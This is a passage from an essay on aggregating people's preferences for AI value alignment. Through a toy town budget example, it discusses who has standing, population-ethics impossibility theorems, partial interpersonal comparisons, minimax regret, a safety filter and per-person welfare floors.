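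A town could give its messaging system to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, then compare how residents there and elsewhere rate the same budgets. Testing the budget itself this way would be harder, because everyone lives with the same one. The town should also record facts such as bus waiting times, since a rise in satisfaction with an unchanged bus service suggests that the residents have changed.

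The trial might show that Chloe, who used to rank the library last, now ranks it first because of what the system did. It couldn't show whether the system had manipulated her or told her about an evening class she turned out to enjoy.

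## Disputes over whose preferences count and which ones

Even if a machine could read anyone's utilities without error and on a common scale, the town would still have to decide whom to scan and which of their wishes to count. Baum raises these questions of standing and measurement in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*.

He argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because they have to be made before it can consult anyone. A democracy can hold a vote on who may vote, but only people who already have the vote can take part. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

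### Who gets a row in the table

Ben has a seven-year-old daughter, Mia, whose utilities are 1 for the roads, 8 for the library and 3 for the buses. If the town adds a row for her, the library wins by 23 points to 18. Whether to count children affects many people, since about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks that leaving children out may not matter much if their parents have standing, since parents care about their children's interests. But Ben may have considered only himself when he rated the options, in which case leaving Mia out ignores her interests. If he instead rated the library highly because Mia loves it, adding a row for her counts her preference twice.

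Future people are easier to overlook because nobody can scan them. A discount factor partly determines how much their welfare counts, even if nobody discusses the question. At 0.9 a year, a point of welfare 70 years from now counts for about 1/1,600 of a point today. The town might ask residents how much the future should matter, but the answer depends heavily on how it asks. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh present gains and losses against future ones. The annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of the variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to their methods.

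Animals can't report their preferences in a questionnaire. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and a robot that learns its values only from farmers doesn't count the cattle's welfare separately. A designer who wanted to include it could observe the cattle's behaviour or scan their brains, but would have to guess what the results mean for their welfare. The alternative is to appoint a person as a proxy to answer for the cattle. A farmer and an animal-rights campaigner would give very different answers, so whoever appoints the proxy largely decides the utilities assigned to the cattle.

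AI systems would raise the opposite problem if they had standing. There could be too many of them, since someone could make a million copies of one system. If each copy counts as a person, whoever pays for the computers controls the sum. If the copies don't count, the town may be excluding beings with as good a claim as its residents, merely because those beings would outvote them. Baum sees no easy solution.

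### When a policy changes who is born

The sum and the average rank budgets identically if the population is fixed, but they can disagree if a budget changes the number of residents. Suppose a childcare budget gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 5 points each and leads to the birth of a fourth resident, who gets 4. The total is 19, against 17 for the roads budget, but the average is only 4.75, against 5.67. The town then has to choose between the two formulas.

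The sum also needs a meaningful zero in this case. If we lower everyone's numbers by 3, the roads win by 8 to 7, because the childcare total includes one more person and so falls by 3 points more. The town must therefore decide what level of welfare makes an additional life neither good nor bad.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that no formula handles such choices acceptably. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest theorem has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal.

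- Quality: there is a perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone has very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any population at the high level. There is a larger population at the low level such that having everyone from both groups at the middle level would be at least as good as having the two groups side by side.
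- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and the first is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

No complete, cycle-free ranking of populations can meet all four conditions. To see why, suppose that 100 is a very high level of welfare, that 1, 2 and 3 are very low levels, and that A below is a population of the kind the quality condition guarantees. Suppose also that 990,000 people are enough for inequality aversion to apply (if they aren't, some larger number is).

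| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 at 100 | 1 million | 100 |
| B | 10,000 at 101 and 990,000 at 1 | 2 million | 2 |
| C | 1 million at 2 | 2 million | 2 |
| D | 1 million at 3 | 3 million | 3 |

B is no worse than A by dominance addition. C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion, and D is better than C by egalitarian dominance. D is therefore better than A. But A is at least as good as D by the quality condition, which is a contradiction.

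No formula can satisfy every condition that produces the circle. The total ranks D above A, so it violates quality. The average and the minimum both violate dominance addition, because between A and B the average falls from 100 to 2 and the minimum falls from 100 to 1.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't maximise a fixed objective. Learning the objective from people would not help, because a complete learned ranking would also have to violate one of the conditions. Blending total and average welfare would not help either, because a blend that seems sensible for today's population could let the total overwhelm the average if technology made a far larger population possible. Some philosophers give up one of the conditions. Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living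 is better than a very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that conclusion into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

He proposes that the system should be uncertain instead. It could leave some pairs of populations unranked. At least two of the four comparisons would have to be left out, because if only A and D were unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that D is better. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more.

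The difficulty with this proposal is that an uncertain system still has to act. Eckersley lists several things it could do when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and he admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing still results in one population rather than another, and a person who is asked faces the same four conditions.

Choosing at random can lead to a bad outcome over a series of decisions. Suppose the system does not rank A against either B or D. It might change its long-term plan from D to A, from A to B, and then from B to C. None of these changes is for the worse by the system's own ranking, but it ends up with a million people who are all worse off than under the original plan.

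Uncertainty may still make a system safer, since a system that stops and asks won't keep pursuing a contested ideal. But it doesn't give a verifier a standard to check the system against. The rule for acting under uncertainty determines what the system does, and someone has to justify that rule.

The theorem matters little for a town choosing between roads and a library, but it matters more for Eckersley's example of a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, because those allocations affect how long and how well people live and whether they can have children.

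### Which of a person's preferences to use

Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while a car that asked how she thinks she should drive would save energy. Both cars are easy to build, and one could argue that either follows her real preferences. A designer could choose the method that gives the better result, but deciding which result is better requires the ethical judgement that the designer consulted her to avoid.

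Many people would rather count informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts. Suppose Chloe gave the library 4 because she didn't know it would open in the evenings, and would have given it 7 if she had known. It would be odd to insist on her 4, and with her 7 the library would have beaten the roads by 18 to 17.

It isn't clear how far an AI should look past people's current preferences to what they would want on reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition goes very far, to what they would want after much more thought. Baum's counterexample is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum doubts that Benatar wanted this before he thought about it carefully, and takes the case as evidence that reflection can make someone's values worse. Designers would also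 have to decide how long people reflect, whether they do it alone or in groups, and how to handle any contradictions that remain.

Verification gets harder with each step. The town can tell Chloe about the opening hours and ask her again, but it can't observe what she would want after a century of reflection. For that, it would have to trust a model of her that nobody can check.

More information doesn't help if people have adapted to deprivation, a problem that Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both stressed. Suppose two tenants have equally leaky roofs. The first got used to hers years ago and would gain 1 point of utility from a repair, while the second would gain 4. If the town can afford only one repair, it maximises total utility by fixing the second tenant's roof. The first tenant isn't misinformed about her roof. To give her claim equal weight, the town would have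 to treat her repair as worth more than the 1 point she would gain. That may well be right, but it replaces her preferences with the town's view of what is good for her.

People also change their preferences deliberately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of practising an art form to appreciate it more. If Ben joins a reading group to learn to love novels, the machine could scan him today and again in five years and get two different but accurate readings. Counting both would require weights for the present and future Ben, which neither reading provides.

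### Wishes about other people's lives

Suppose the town has 100 residents and is considering banning one of them, Dev, from the library. Dev would lose 9 points of welfare. The other 99 dislike him slightly, so each would gain 0.1 points from knowing that he can't get in. Their gains add up to 9.9, so the ban would raise total welfare by 0.9.

The LessWrong post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical AI system that follows majority rule and must choose any option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy having the system hurt the other 49% as much as possible, it does so. Real majorities rarely go that far, partly because oppression is risky and expensive, but a powerful enough AI system could remove the risk and expense.

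John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, proposed excluding malicious preferences. Without them, the ban lowers total welfare by 9 points, so Dev can keep his library card. But excluding them requires three assumptions.

The verifier first has to know people's motives, because different motives can produce the same utility gain. A resident might gain 0.1 because she dislikes Dev or because he talks loudly while she reads. Someone also has to decide which motives are malicious. Most people who want a burglar in prison want something bad to happen to him, but they would call it justice. Baum observes that ideas about who is too mad or antisocial to count have changed dramatically over time, so today's ideas may be wrong too.

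The third presupposition is that we can remove the bad wishes about other people and keep the good ones. Ignoring every preference about other people's lives would be simpler, but it would also discard Ben's wish for Mia to be happy. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality can be part of what that person values.

A comment in the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that no list of forbidden preferences would be long enough. Its example is George, who wants heretics put in whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret. His wish doesn't mention anyone's suffering, so a filter for cruelty could easily miss it. The comment proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the system adopts. This would protect Dev by giving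 him a right, but Sen's example of Prude and Lewd showed that such rights can conflict with what everybody prefers.

The same post argues against adding up utilities after rescaling everyone's to have the same variance. In its example, Bob gives the highest possible utility to one outcome and the lowest to all the others, whereas most people have many outcomes close to their best and many close to their worst. Bob's utilities vary very little, so the rescaling greatly widens the gap between his favorite outcome and the rest.

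With N possible outcomes, the gap between Bob's best and worst outcomes becomes about √N points. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly, the gap becomes about 3.5 points, however many outcomes there are. Seventy yes-or-no decisions produce about 10²¹ possible outcomes, which makes Bob's gap about 34 billion points. If his favourite outcome is the worst possible one for 8 billion people with evenly spread utilities, they lose at most 28 billion points between them, so Bob gets his way, whether or not he is malicious.

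The argument works against that kind of rescaling, but not against every normalised sum. If everyone's utilities ran from 0 to 1, Bob's gap would be 1, like everyone else's. The argument's strength also depends on how the designer counts outcomes. With only three budgets to choose from, Bob would have slightly less influence than someone with evenly spaced utilities.

The post also criticises a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which a delegate for each person negotiates as if a lottery will settle the vote. Suppose one of 1,000 delegates represents Bill, who wants everyone to suffer. If Bill's plan would leave each person 1,000 points worse off, a one-in-1,000 chance of it leaves them 1 point worse off on average, so they would each give up as much as 1 point to change his vote. If his plan would leave each person 10,000 points worse off, they would each give up as much as 10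 points.

A comment on an earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, replies that this works only if utilities are unbounded. If they run from 0 to 10, nobody would concede more than 0.01 points to Bill. This is a good answer to a lone sadist, but if 100 of the 1,000 delegates agreed with him, the limit would rise to 1 point.

### Values that preferences leave out

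Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to start from preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. Someone may prefer one answer to another because it is more honest, funnier, or kinder, but the preference alone doesn't show which. Without knowing the reason, we can't tell what the person would say about a kind of answer they have never seen.

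Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks every combination of them. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may not prefer either option, but that doesn't make the two equally good. If they were equal, an extra $100 for moving should settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments which found that people have such gaps.

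An earlier example measured Ben's utility from the buses by finding the chance of getting the library, rather than the roads, that he would accept in exchange. If he has a preferential gap, no single chance fits. He might clearly prefer the buses when the chance is below 40%, prefer the gamble when it is above 80%, and be unable to say in between. On the scale where each resident's worst budget gets 0 and best gets 1, the total for the buses could then be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8. The other two budgets each total 1.5, so the buses could come first or last. Even if the machine worked perfectly, it could not settle which, because Ben has no exact utility for the buses.

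The best reply in defence of using preferences is that people have to choose anyway. The person in the example will either move or stay, and a town has to pass some budget. Whoever decides makes a trade-off between the values at stake, and a utility function makes that trade-off explicit. It can include honesty, humour and kindness as separate features, each with its own weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and that a learned score can work well there. But they object to assuming that people can always make such trade-offs. When someone who can't decide is forced to choose, their choice is poor evidence that the option they took was better for them. This seems right, and the problem affects RLHF directly. If people who are torn between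 two responses pick at random, the fitted model gives both the same score, just as it would if nobody cared which one they got.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles instead of maximising anyone's preferences. A good assistant, for example, helps with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For an AI system that helps plan a town's budget, the standard might resemble what residents expect of a good finance officer. But residents may disagree about that too, so they would still need a way to reach agreement.

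### Settling disputes by a fair procedure

The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that we look for fair principles for AI systems that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, instead of looking for the true moral theory. His reason is that these people have to live with the same systems. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for values that many traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society; and combining people's views through a vote or something similar.

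In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue that AI systems should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process, because developers owe a justification to the people their systems affect. Showing that a system is helpful, or that it follows its user's intentions, doesn't justify its effects on people other than the user.

Unlike maximising welfare, using a fair procedure does not require anyone to measure people's utilities. Someone may accept a budget they dislike if they had a fair chance to argue against it. But people also disagree about what is fair. Harsanyi and Rawls, for instance, disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society.

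*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles for an AI model to follow from about 1,000 American adults in 2023. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support across different opinion groups, and turned them into a constitution. They then trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to these principles.

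The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic wrote. A model trained on the public's version did as well on tests of language and mathematics as a model trained on Anthropic's, and people found the two about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. But the public's constitution kept only statements with broad support, which excluded the most divisive ones, so it offers the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most.

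Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) studied such disagreements in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in giving a good answer, and wrote up the result as a value. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser in that situation. These judgements link the values into a network called a moral graph, in which the values that most people consider wiser rank highest.

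About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't come out on top. Those results are impressive for a topic like abortion, but they come from people who took part and were judging a method that someone else had designed. Nobody outside the United States had a say in either exercise, although people in many countries use the models that American companies train.

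### What a verified procedure establishes

A town could verify much of a process in which a sample of people vote on principles for an AI system. It could check that the organisers drew the sample as they said they would, recorded every vote and applied the published rule correctly, and that the developers trained the system on the resulting principles. It would need separate tests to check whether the system follows those principles. None of these checks requires knowing anyone's utilities, so they avoid most of the obstacles to verifying welfare.

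An audit of where an AI system's principles came from can establish that they have the right origin, but the principles could still make most people worse off, for instance if the participants misjudged the consequences. The rule for how much influence each person gets also matters, and the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is an extreme example. Tay learned from everyone who talked to it, so the users who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. An audit could have confirmed that Tay had learned from its users as designed. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have produced better results.

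The town also has to choose the procedure, and the residents may disagree about that for the same reasons. Suppose the candidate rules are the sum of the original points, which selects the roads; the minimum, which selects the library; and the sum after rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which selects the buses. If the residents know this, Ana will vote for the first rule, Ben for the second and Chloe for the third. Their majority preferences between the rules form the same cycle as their majority preferences between the budgets. They could adopt a rule for choosing between these rules, but they would have to choose that rule too.

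The problem is less severe if people choose the rule before they know what it will select. Ana might then agree to the minimum because she could be the worst-off resident next year. People may also agree more easily on a procedure than on an outcome. But they can often tell in advance who will gain from a rule about standing, such as one that gives votes to children, commuters or copies of an AI system. Those who don't yet have a vote also can't take part in choosing the rule.

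In practice, towns stop the regress by relying on institutions they already have. A council can adopt the rule under existing law, and residents who object can vote the council out. A verifier could then confirm that the budget system follows a rule the council had the authority to adopt. But the commuter who uses the roads and Mia, who is seven, could not vote for that council.

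## Guarantees that hold despite unknown or disputed utilities

Residents who disagree about how much Ana's utility should count, or whether Mia's should count at all, may still agree that one budget is worse than another. A verifier can look for claims like this, which stay true however the disagreement turns out. These claims are weaker than a guarantee of the highest possible welfare, but some are enough to make real decisions.

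### Improvements for everyone

The safest claim is that one option is better than another for every person. The better option then has a higher sum of utilities and a higher minimum utility, whatever weights we give people, and nobody has to compare Ana's gain with Ben's. For example, all three residents prefer the library budget Y to its near-copy Y′, so a verifier could certify that a system should never choose Y′ when Y is available.

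The town can't certify anything about its three original budgets this way, because residents disagree about every pair. Unanimity is even less likely in larger towns. If each person's preference between two options were an independent coin toss, three people would agree 25% of the time, and twenty people about once in 500,000 times. Real preferences are correlated (almost everyone wants potholes fixed, for example), so agreement is more common than this, but a single dissenter is still enough to leave two options unranked.

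*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes a school of economists who accept this limit. They recommend only changes that make nobody worse off than under the status quo, and leave everything else to politics.

Payments can make everyone better off when changing the budget alone would not. Suppose the roads budget is already in force, and a dollar is again worth 0.04 points to Ana and 0.01 to Ben and Chloe. The town switches to the library budget, and Ben pays Ana and Chloe $120 each. Ana loses 4 points from the switch but gains 4.8 from the money, Chloe loses 1 and gains 1.2, and Ben gains 3 from the switch but loses 2.4 from the payments. A verifier can confirm that everyone benefits by asking each person whether they accept the deal.

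However, Ben must actually pay Ana and Chloe. Some economists recommend any policy whose winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Without the payment, Ana and Chloe would be worse off. The result also depends on which budget the town starts with. If the library budget were already in force, Ben would have no reason to pay anyone. People who think the status quo is unjust can object that this standard gives a veto to those who benefit from the status quo.

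### Agreement across a range of weights

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which utilities are either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains the compromise Sen proposed. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed all the other Romans' losses. Suppose Nero gained 10 points of utility and a million others lost 1 point each. The fire would then raise total welfare only if Nero's points counted more than 100,000 times as much as anyone else's. We can reject a weight that large without knowing the right weight for Nero.

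Sen's method starts with the set of admissible lists of weights, which are the ones the verifier can't rule out. This set is a convex cone, meaning that any mixture of two admissible lists is also admissible, and so is any positive multiple of an admissible list. One option ranks above another only if it has the higher weighted sum under every admissible list. This ranks more pairs than unanimity does, but it may leave some unranked.

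Suppose Ben and Chloe each have weight 1 and Ana has weight *a*. The roads then score 9*a* + 8, the library 5*a* + 10, and the buses *a* + 11.

| Ana's weight | Roads | Library | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

The buses have the highest score if Ana's weight, a, is below 0.25, the library if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the roads if it is above 0.5. A verifier can therefore certify the roads as best to anyone who gives Ana at least half the weight of the others (at exactly half, the library ties). Someone who gives Ana a weight of 0.6 and someone who gives her 3 can both accept the certificate without settling their disagreement.

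We can do the same when all three weights are uncertain. Suppose nobody's weight is more than k times anyone else's. The worst case for choosing one budget over another gives the most weight to the people who lose from the choice and the least to those who gain. The first budget therefore ranks higher under all the allowed weights whenever the total gains are more than k times the total losses.

| Comparison | Gains | Losses | Ranking holds for k below |
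|---|---|---|---|
| Roads over library | 5 (Ana 4, Chloe 1) | 3 (Ben) | 1.67 |
| Library over buses | 5 (Ana 4, Ben 1) | 2 (Chloe) | 2.5 |
| Roads over buses | 8 (Ana) | 3 (Ben 2, Chloe 1) | 2.67 |

If weights may differ by a factor of 2, the verifier can rule out the buses but can't choose between the roads and the library. If they may differ by a factor of 3, it can't rank any option above another.

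Disputes about standing fit the same framework, because leaving someone out is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Mia's utilities are 1 for the roads, 8 for the library and 3 for the buses. If everyone else has a weight of 1, the roads rank above the library only if her weight is below 0.29. But the buses come last at any weight from 0 to 1, so the town can drop them before deciding whether children have standing.

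This method requires each resident's cardinal utilities, a starting scale from which to measure the weights, and someone to set the range of weights. One resident who insists that Ana might deserve a weight of 0.01 can void the certificate for the roads, and a council that ignores this resident takes a side in the dispute over weights. People who reject sums altogether, because they care most about whoever is worst off, have no reason to accept the result even if every weight in the range gives the same one. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) develops a variant in which a person's weight changes with the options, so that people have more say on questions they feel strongly about relative to some norm, but the town would also have to agree on that norm.

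### Rough comparisons of who is better off

Sen's method compares gains and losses, while Pivato's ranks combinations of a mind and its circumstances by how well off the person is. In Pivato's example, Zara and her family are healthy, comfortable and safe, while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp. Nearly everyone would agree that Zara is better off, but if the two lived in similar circumstances, we might have no idea who was better off.

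The ranking has to meet two conditions. When it compares two situations of the same person, it must follow that person's own preferences. And for any situation Zara could be in, there must be a situation, perhaps an extreme one, in which Juan would be at least as well off as she is, and another in which he would be no better off. The ranking may leave Juan's situations between those two unranked against Zara's.

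Pivato gives two readings of these gaps. On the first, there is a true answer that nobody knows, and better evidence could fill some of the gaps. On the second, there is no fact about which of the two is better off, so no evidence could fill them. A verifier can use the ranking on either reading, but should expect research to extend it only if the first is right.

Pivato's evidence that people can make such comparisons is that they compare different versions of themselves. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager, or save money because it will matter more to her in old age. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that comparisons between different minds are meaningless, but it is weaker support for comparing Ana with Ben, since neither of them remembers being the other.

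Comparing utility levels between people can help when they disagree about the formula. From lowest to highest, the residents' utilities are 3, 5 and 9 under the roads, 4, 5 and 6 under the library, and 1, 5 and 6 under the buses. The roads and the library each match or beat the buses at every position. A formula that treats people alike and never counts a gain as a loss therefore can't rank the buses above either of them. The sum, the minimum, the power means and the Gini rule all meet these conditions, so residents who disagree about which of them to use can still drop the buses.

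However, that argument depends on precise comparisons. It relies on Chloe being exactly as well off with better roads as Ben is with more buses, since both have a utility of 5. If the verifier could detect only differences of 2 points or more, the buses would stay on the list. Pivato expects rough comparisons to be enough for questions such as whether to pay for disaster relief or quarantine a few people to protect millions, but choices about a town's budget are rarely so clear-cut.

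### Choosing when the weights disagree

Suppose the residents agree only that Ana's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8. Each of the three budgets is best for some weight in that range, but the town has to pass one.

One option is minimax regret, a rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. A budget's regret at a given weight is how far its score falls below the best budget's score at that weight. The town picks the budget whose largest regret over the range of weights is smallest. Here we only need to check the two ends of the range, because the largest regret always occurs at one of them.

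| | Regret if Ana's weight is 0.2 | Regret if it is 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Library | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Buses | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The town chooses the library, and the verifier can certify that the library's score is within 1.2 points of the best under every admissible weight. This is more useful to a town that has to act than a report that the budgets are unranked.

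But the choice depends on details that few residents would think about. If the range runs from 0.2 to 1, the library's largest regret rises to 2 and the town chooses the roads. The choice also depends on which weights we hold fixed. Suppose we instead give Ana a weight of 1 and let Ben's and Chloe's shared weight run from 1 to 5. This covers the same range of proportions, but the largest regret is now 7 for the roads and 2 for the library, so the town chooses the library again.

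Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose the range is again 0.2 to 0.8, and someone proposes a more expensive roads budget that gives Ana 10, Ben 3 and Chloe 4.5. Its largest regret is 1.7, so the town doesn't choose it. But it raises the library's largest regret to 1.5, so the town now chooses the original roads budget.

Someone who thinks some weights are more plausible than others will object that the rule depends only on the extreme weights. If every weight from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely, the average weight is 0.5, and the roads and the library tie.

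### Blocking actions that rule out an acceptable future

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's weaker guarantee does not require finding the best budget. The town sets a floor, ω, for expected future discounted welfare. An action is acceptable if the best available policy could still achieve at least ω afterwards, averaged over the states the action might lead to. A policy is safe if, in any state, every action it might take is acceptable, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is meant to keep the town out of what they call destructive states. For instance, selling the water supply to fund a year of free services might please everyone at first but leave no good options afterwards.

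They enforce this with a filter, which can go around any system, including one built on a language model that nobody fully understands:

1. The system gives a probability to each budget it might choose.
2. The planner from their near-optimality theorem estimates each budget's total value, which is the welfare of the first year plus γ times the best achievable welfare after it.
3. The filter removes every budget whose estimate is below γω + U_max + α, where U_max is the highest possible utility.
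4. The system chooses among the remaining budgets. If there are none, it stops.

The first year contributes at most U_max to the total. If the total is at least γω + U_max, the later years contribute at least γω, so the future is worth at least ω. The margin α covers errors in the estimate.

The filter is deliberately cautious. With utilities from 1 to 10, γ = 0.9 and ω = 50, a budget needs a score of 55 to pass, even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose a budget has a first-year welfare of 3 and leads to a future worth 55. Its score is 3 + 0.9 × 55 = 52.5, so the filter blocks it even though that future is above the floor of 50.

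Errors in the world model raise the required score. In their formula, the part of α due to model error is 2ΔU√(d/2)/(1 − γ)² when d is small, where d again measures the model's largest error. In the example this is 1,800 × √(d/2). The table shows the score a budget needs before we add any sampling error, and how far the model would have to misjudge an even chance, such as that of winning the state grant, to produce each d.

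| Mistake about a 50% chance | d | Score required (highest possible is 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55 |
| 0.25 percentage points | 0.0000125 | 59.5 |
| 2.2 points | 0.001 | 95.2 |
| 2.5 points | 0.00125 | 100 |
| 7 points | 0.01 | 182.3 |

An error of a quarter of a point made the near-optimality guarantee empty for the same town, but here the loss is only 4.5 points. The filter is therefore much less sensitive to model error. It still blocks every budget once d exceeds 0.00125, and few forecasters could promise to be within 2.5 points on every question about a town's future. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that with a poor enough model, the system will not act at all.

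The filter also needs the planner's enormous tree of simulated futures. Even with perfect predictions and no sampling error, the planner has to look at least 14 years ahead before any budget can pass. Suppose it looks 30 years ahead, surveys every resident, simulates a million next states for each estimate, and compares two budgets with δ at 5%. Sampling error and stopping at 30 years then add about 17 points to the required score, and the planner has to simulate more than 10¹⁸⁰ states.

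The formula for the fourth step seems to contain a slip. After the filter removes some budgets, the probabilities of the rest must grow to add up to 1. The formula divides each by 1 − Π, where Π is the total probability of the remaining budgets, but it should divide by Π. Suppose the system chooses the roads budget with probability 50%, the library budget with 30% and the bus budget with 20%, and the filter blocks the bus budget. Dividing by 0.8 gives 62.5% and 37.5%, but dividing by 0.2 gives 250% and 150%. The slip doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on which budgets the system might choose.

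The definition of safety is weaker than the name suggests because it only limits the average over possible futures. Suppose a budget has an even chance of leading to a future worth 100, the best possible, or one worth 10, in which everyone has the lowest possible utility forever. The average is 55, so with perfect predictions the budget passes if its first-year welfare is at least 5.5. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that if the filter blocks everything, the town is very probably not in a destructive state. That doesn't follow from their definition, since this budget would put the town in a destructive state half the time.

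The guarantee also concerns what the best policy could achieve, which may not be the policy the system follows. The system could give every resident a utility of 1 every year and still count as safe, as long as a better system could always have repaired the damage. A town that relies on this guarantee must be able to notice poor results and replace the system. It also needs a plan for when the system stops, because going without a budget has consequences that the filter hasn't checked.

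Most importantly, the method still assumes an agreed measure of welfare. If the measure is average utility, a future in which five of nine residents have a utility of 1 forever and the other four have 10 is worth exactly 50, so it meets the floor. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would call that future destructive, but the theorem does not cover the minimum as a measure of welfare. The town could respect several views by running the filter once for each finite power mean and list of weights that residents accept, and allowing only the budgets that pass every time. This would make the certificate acceptable to more people, but it would also block more budgets.

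### Limits on harm to each person

A limit on how much any one person may lose would protect those five residents. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below a floor. In their impact space, where each person's welfare is a weighted sum of a system's effects, each floor is a single linear inequality, so the problem remains easy to solve. They suggest setting the floor at what each person would get from a system that chooses at random, at what they would get from a random dictatorship, or at the highest minimum welfare that any system can achieve. They also suggest a floor that limits each person's loss to a fixed share of the most they could have gained.

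Suppose the town can switch between its three budgets from year to year. If it uses each equally often, Ana and Chloe average 5 points and Ben averages 4.67. We can treat these averages as baselines and limit how far each person may fall below their own.

| Largest loss allowed | Years with roads | Years with library | Years with buses | Total utility per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 14.67 |
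| 0.5 points | 61% | 39% | 0% | 16.22 |
| 1 point | 78% | 22% | 0% | 16.56 |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 17 |

If nobody may lose anything, the town has to use equal rotation, because every other plan leaves someone worse off. Allowing a loss of half a point recovers two-thirds of the difference.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects, so a dispute about floors is partly a dispute about weights. With a limit of 1 point, only Ben is at his floor, and the plan maximises a sum in which his utility counts 1.67 times as much as the others'.

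Floors have an advantage for a verifier, though. Checking that Ben does at least as well as under equal rotation requires only Ben's own utilities. So does checking that he loses no more than a tenth of the most he could have gained. The system's designers compare people when they maximise the total, but if they get those comparisons wrong, the floors still hold. (A limit of 1 point for everyone does need a common unit, and the highest minimum needs comparable levels.)

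Wojtowicz and colleagues tested such floors on the language-model responses in their study, using the fitted preferences of 2,387 people. Without floors, some people did worse than under random choice, whether the system maximised total welfare, used RLHF or used random dictatorship. Adding floors removed those losses, but average welfare fell as the floors got stricter, mostly because meeting them for a small number of people left others worse off. The floors are based on fitted preferences, which predicted only about three-quarters of people's new choices, so someone whose real preferences differ from the estimate could still end up below the floor.

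A designer can instead set floors for groups, using each group's average preference. Group floors require less data about each person but can hide losses within a group. Together, Ben and Chloe get 9.67 points under equal rotation and 10 under the library, so the library meets a floor for the pair even though Chloe drops from 5 to 4.

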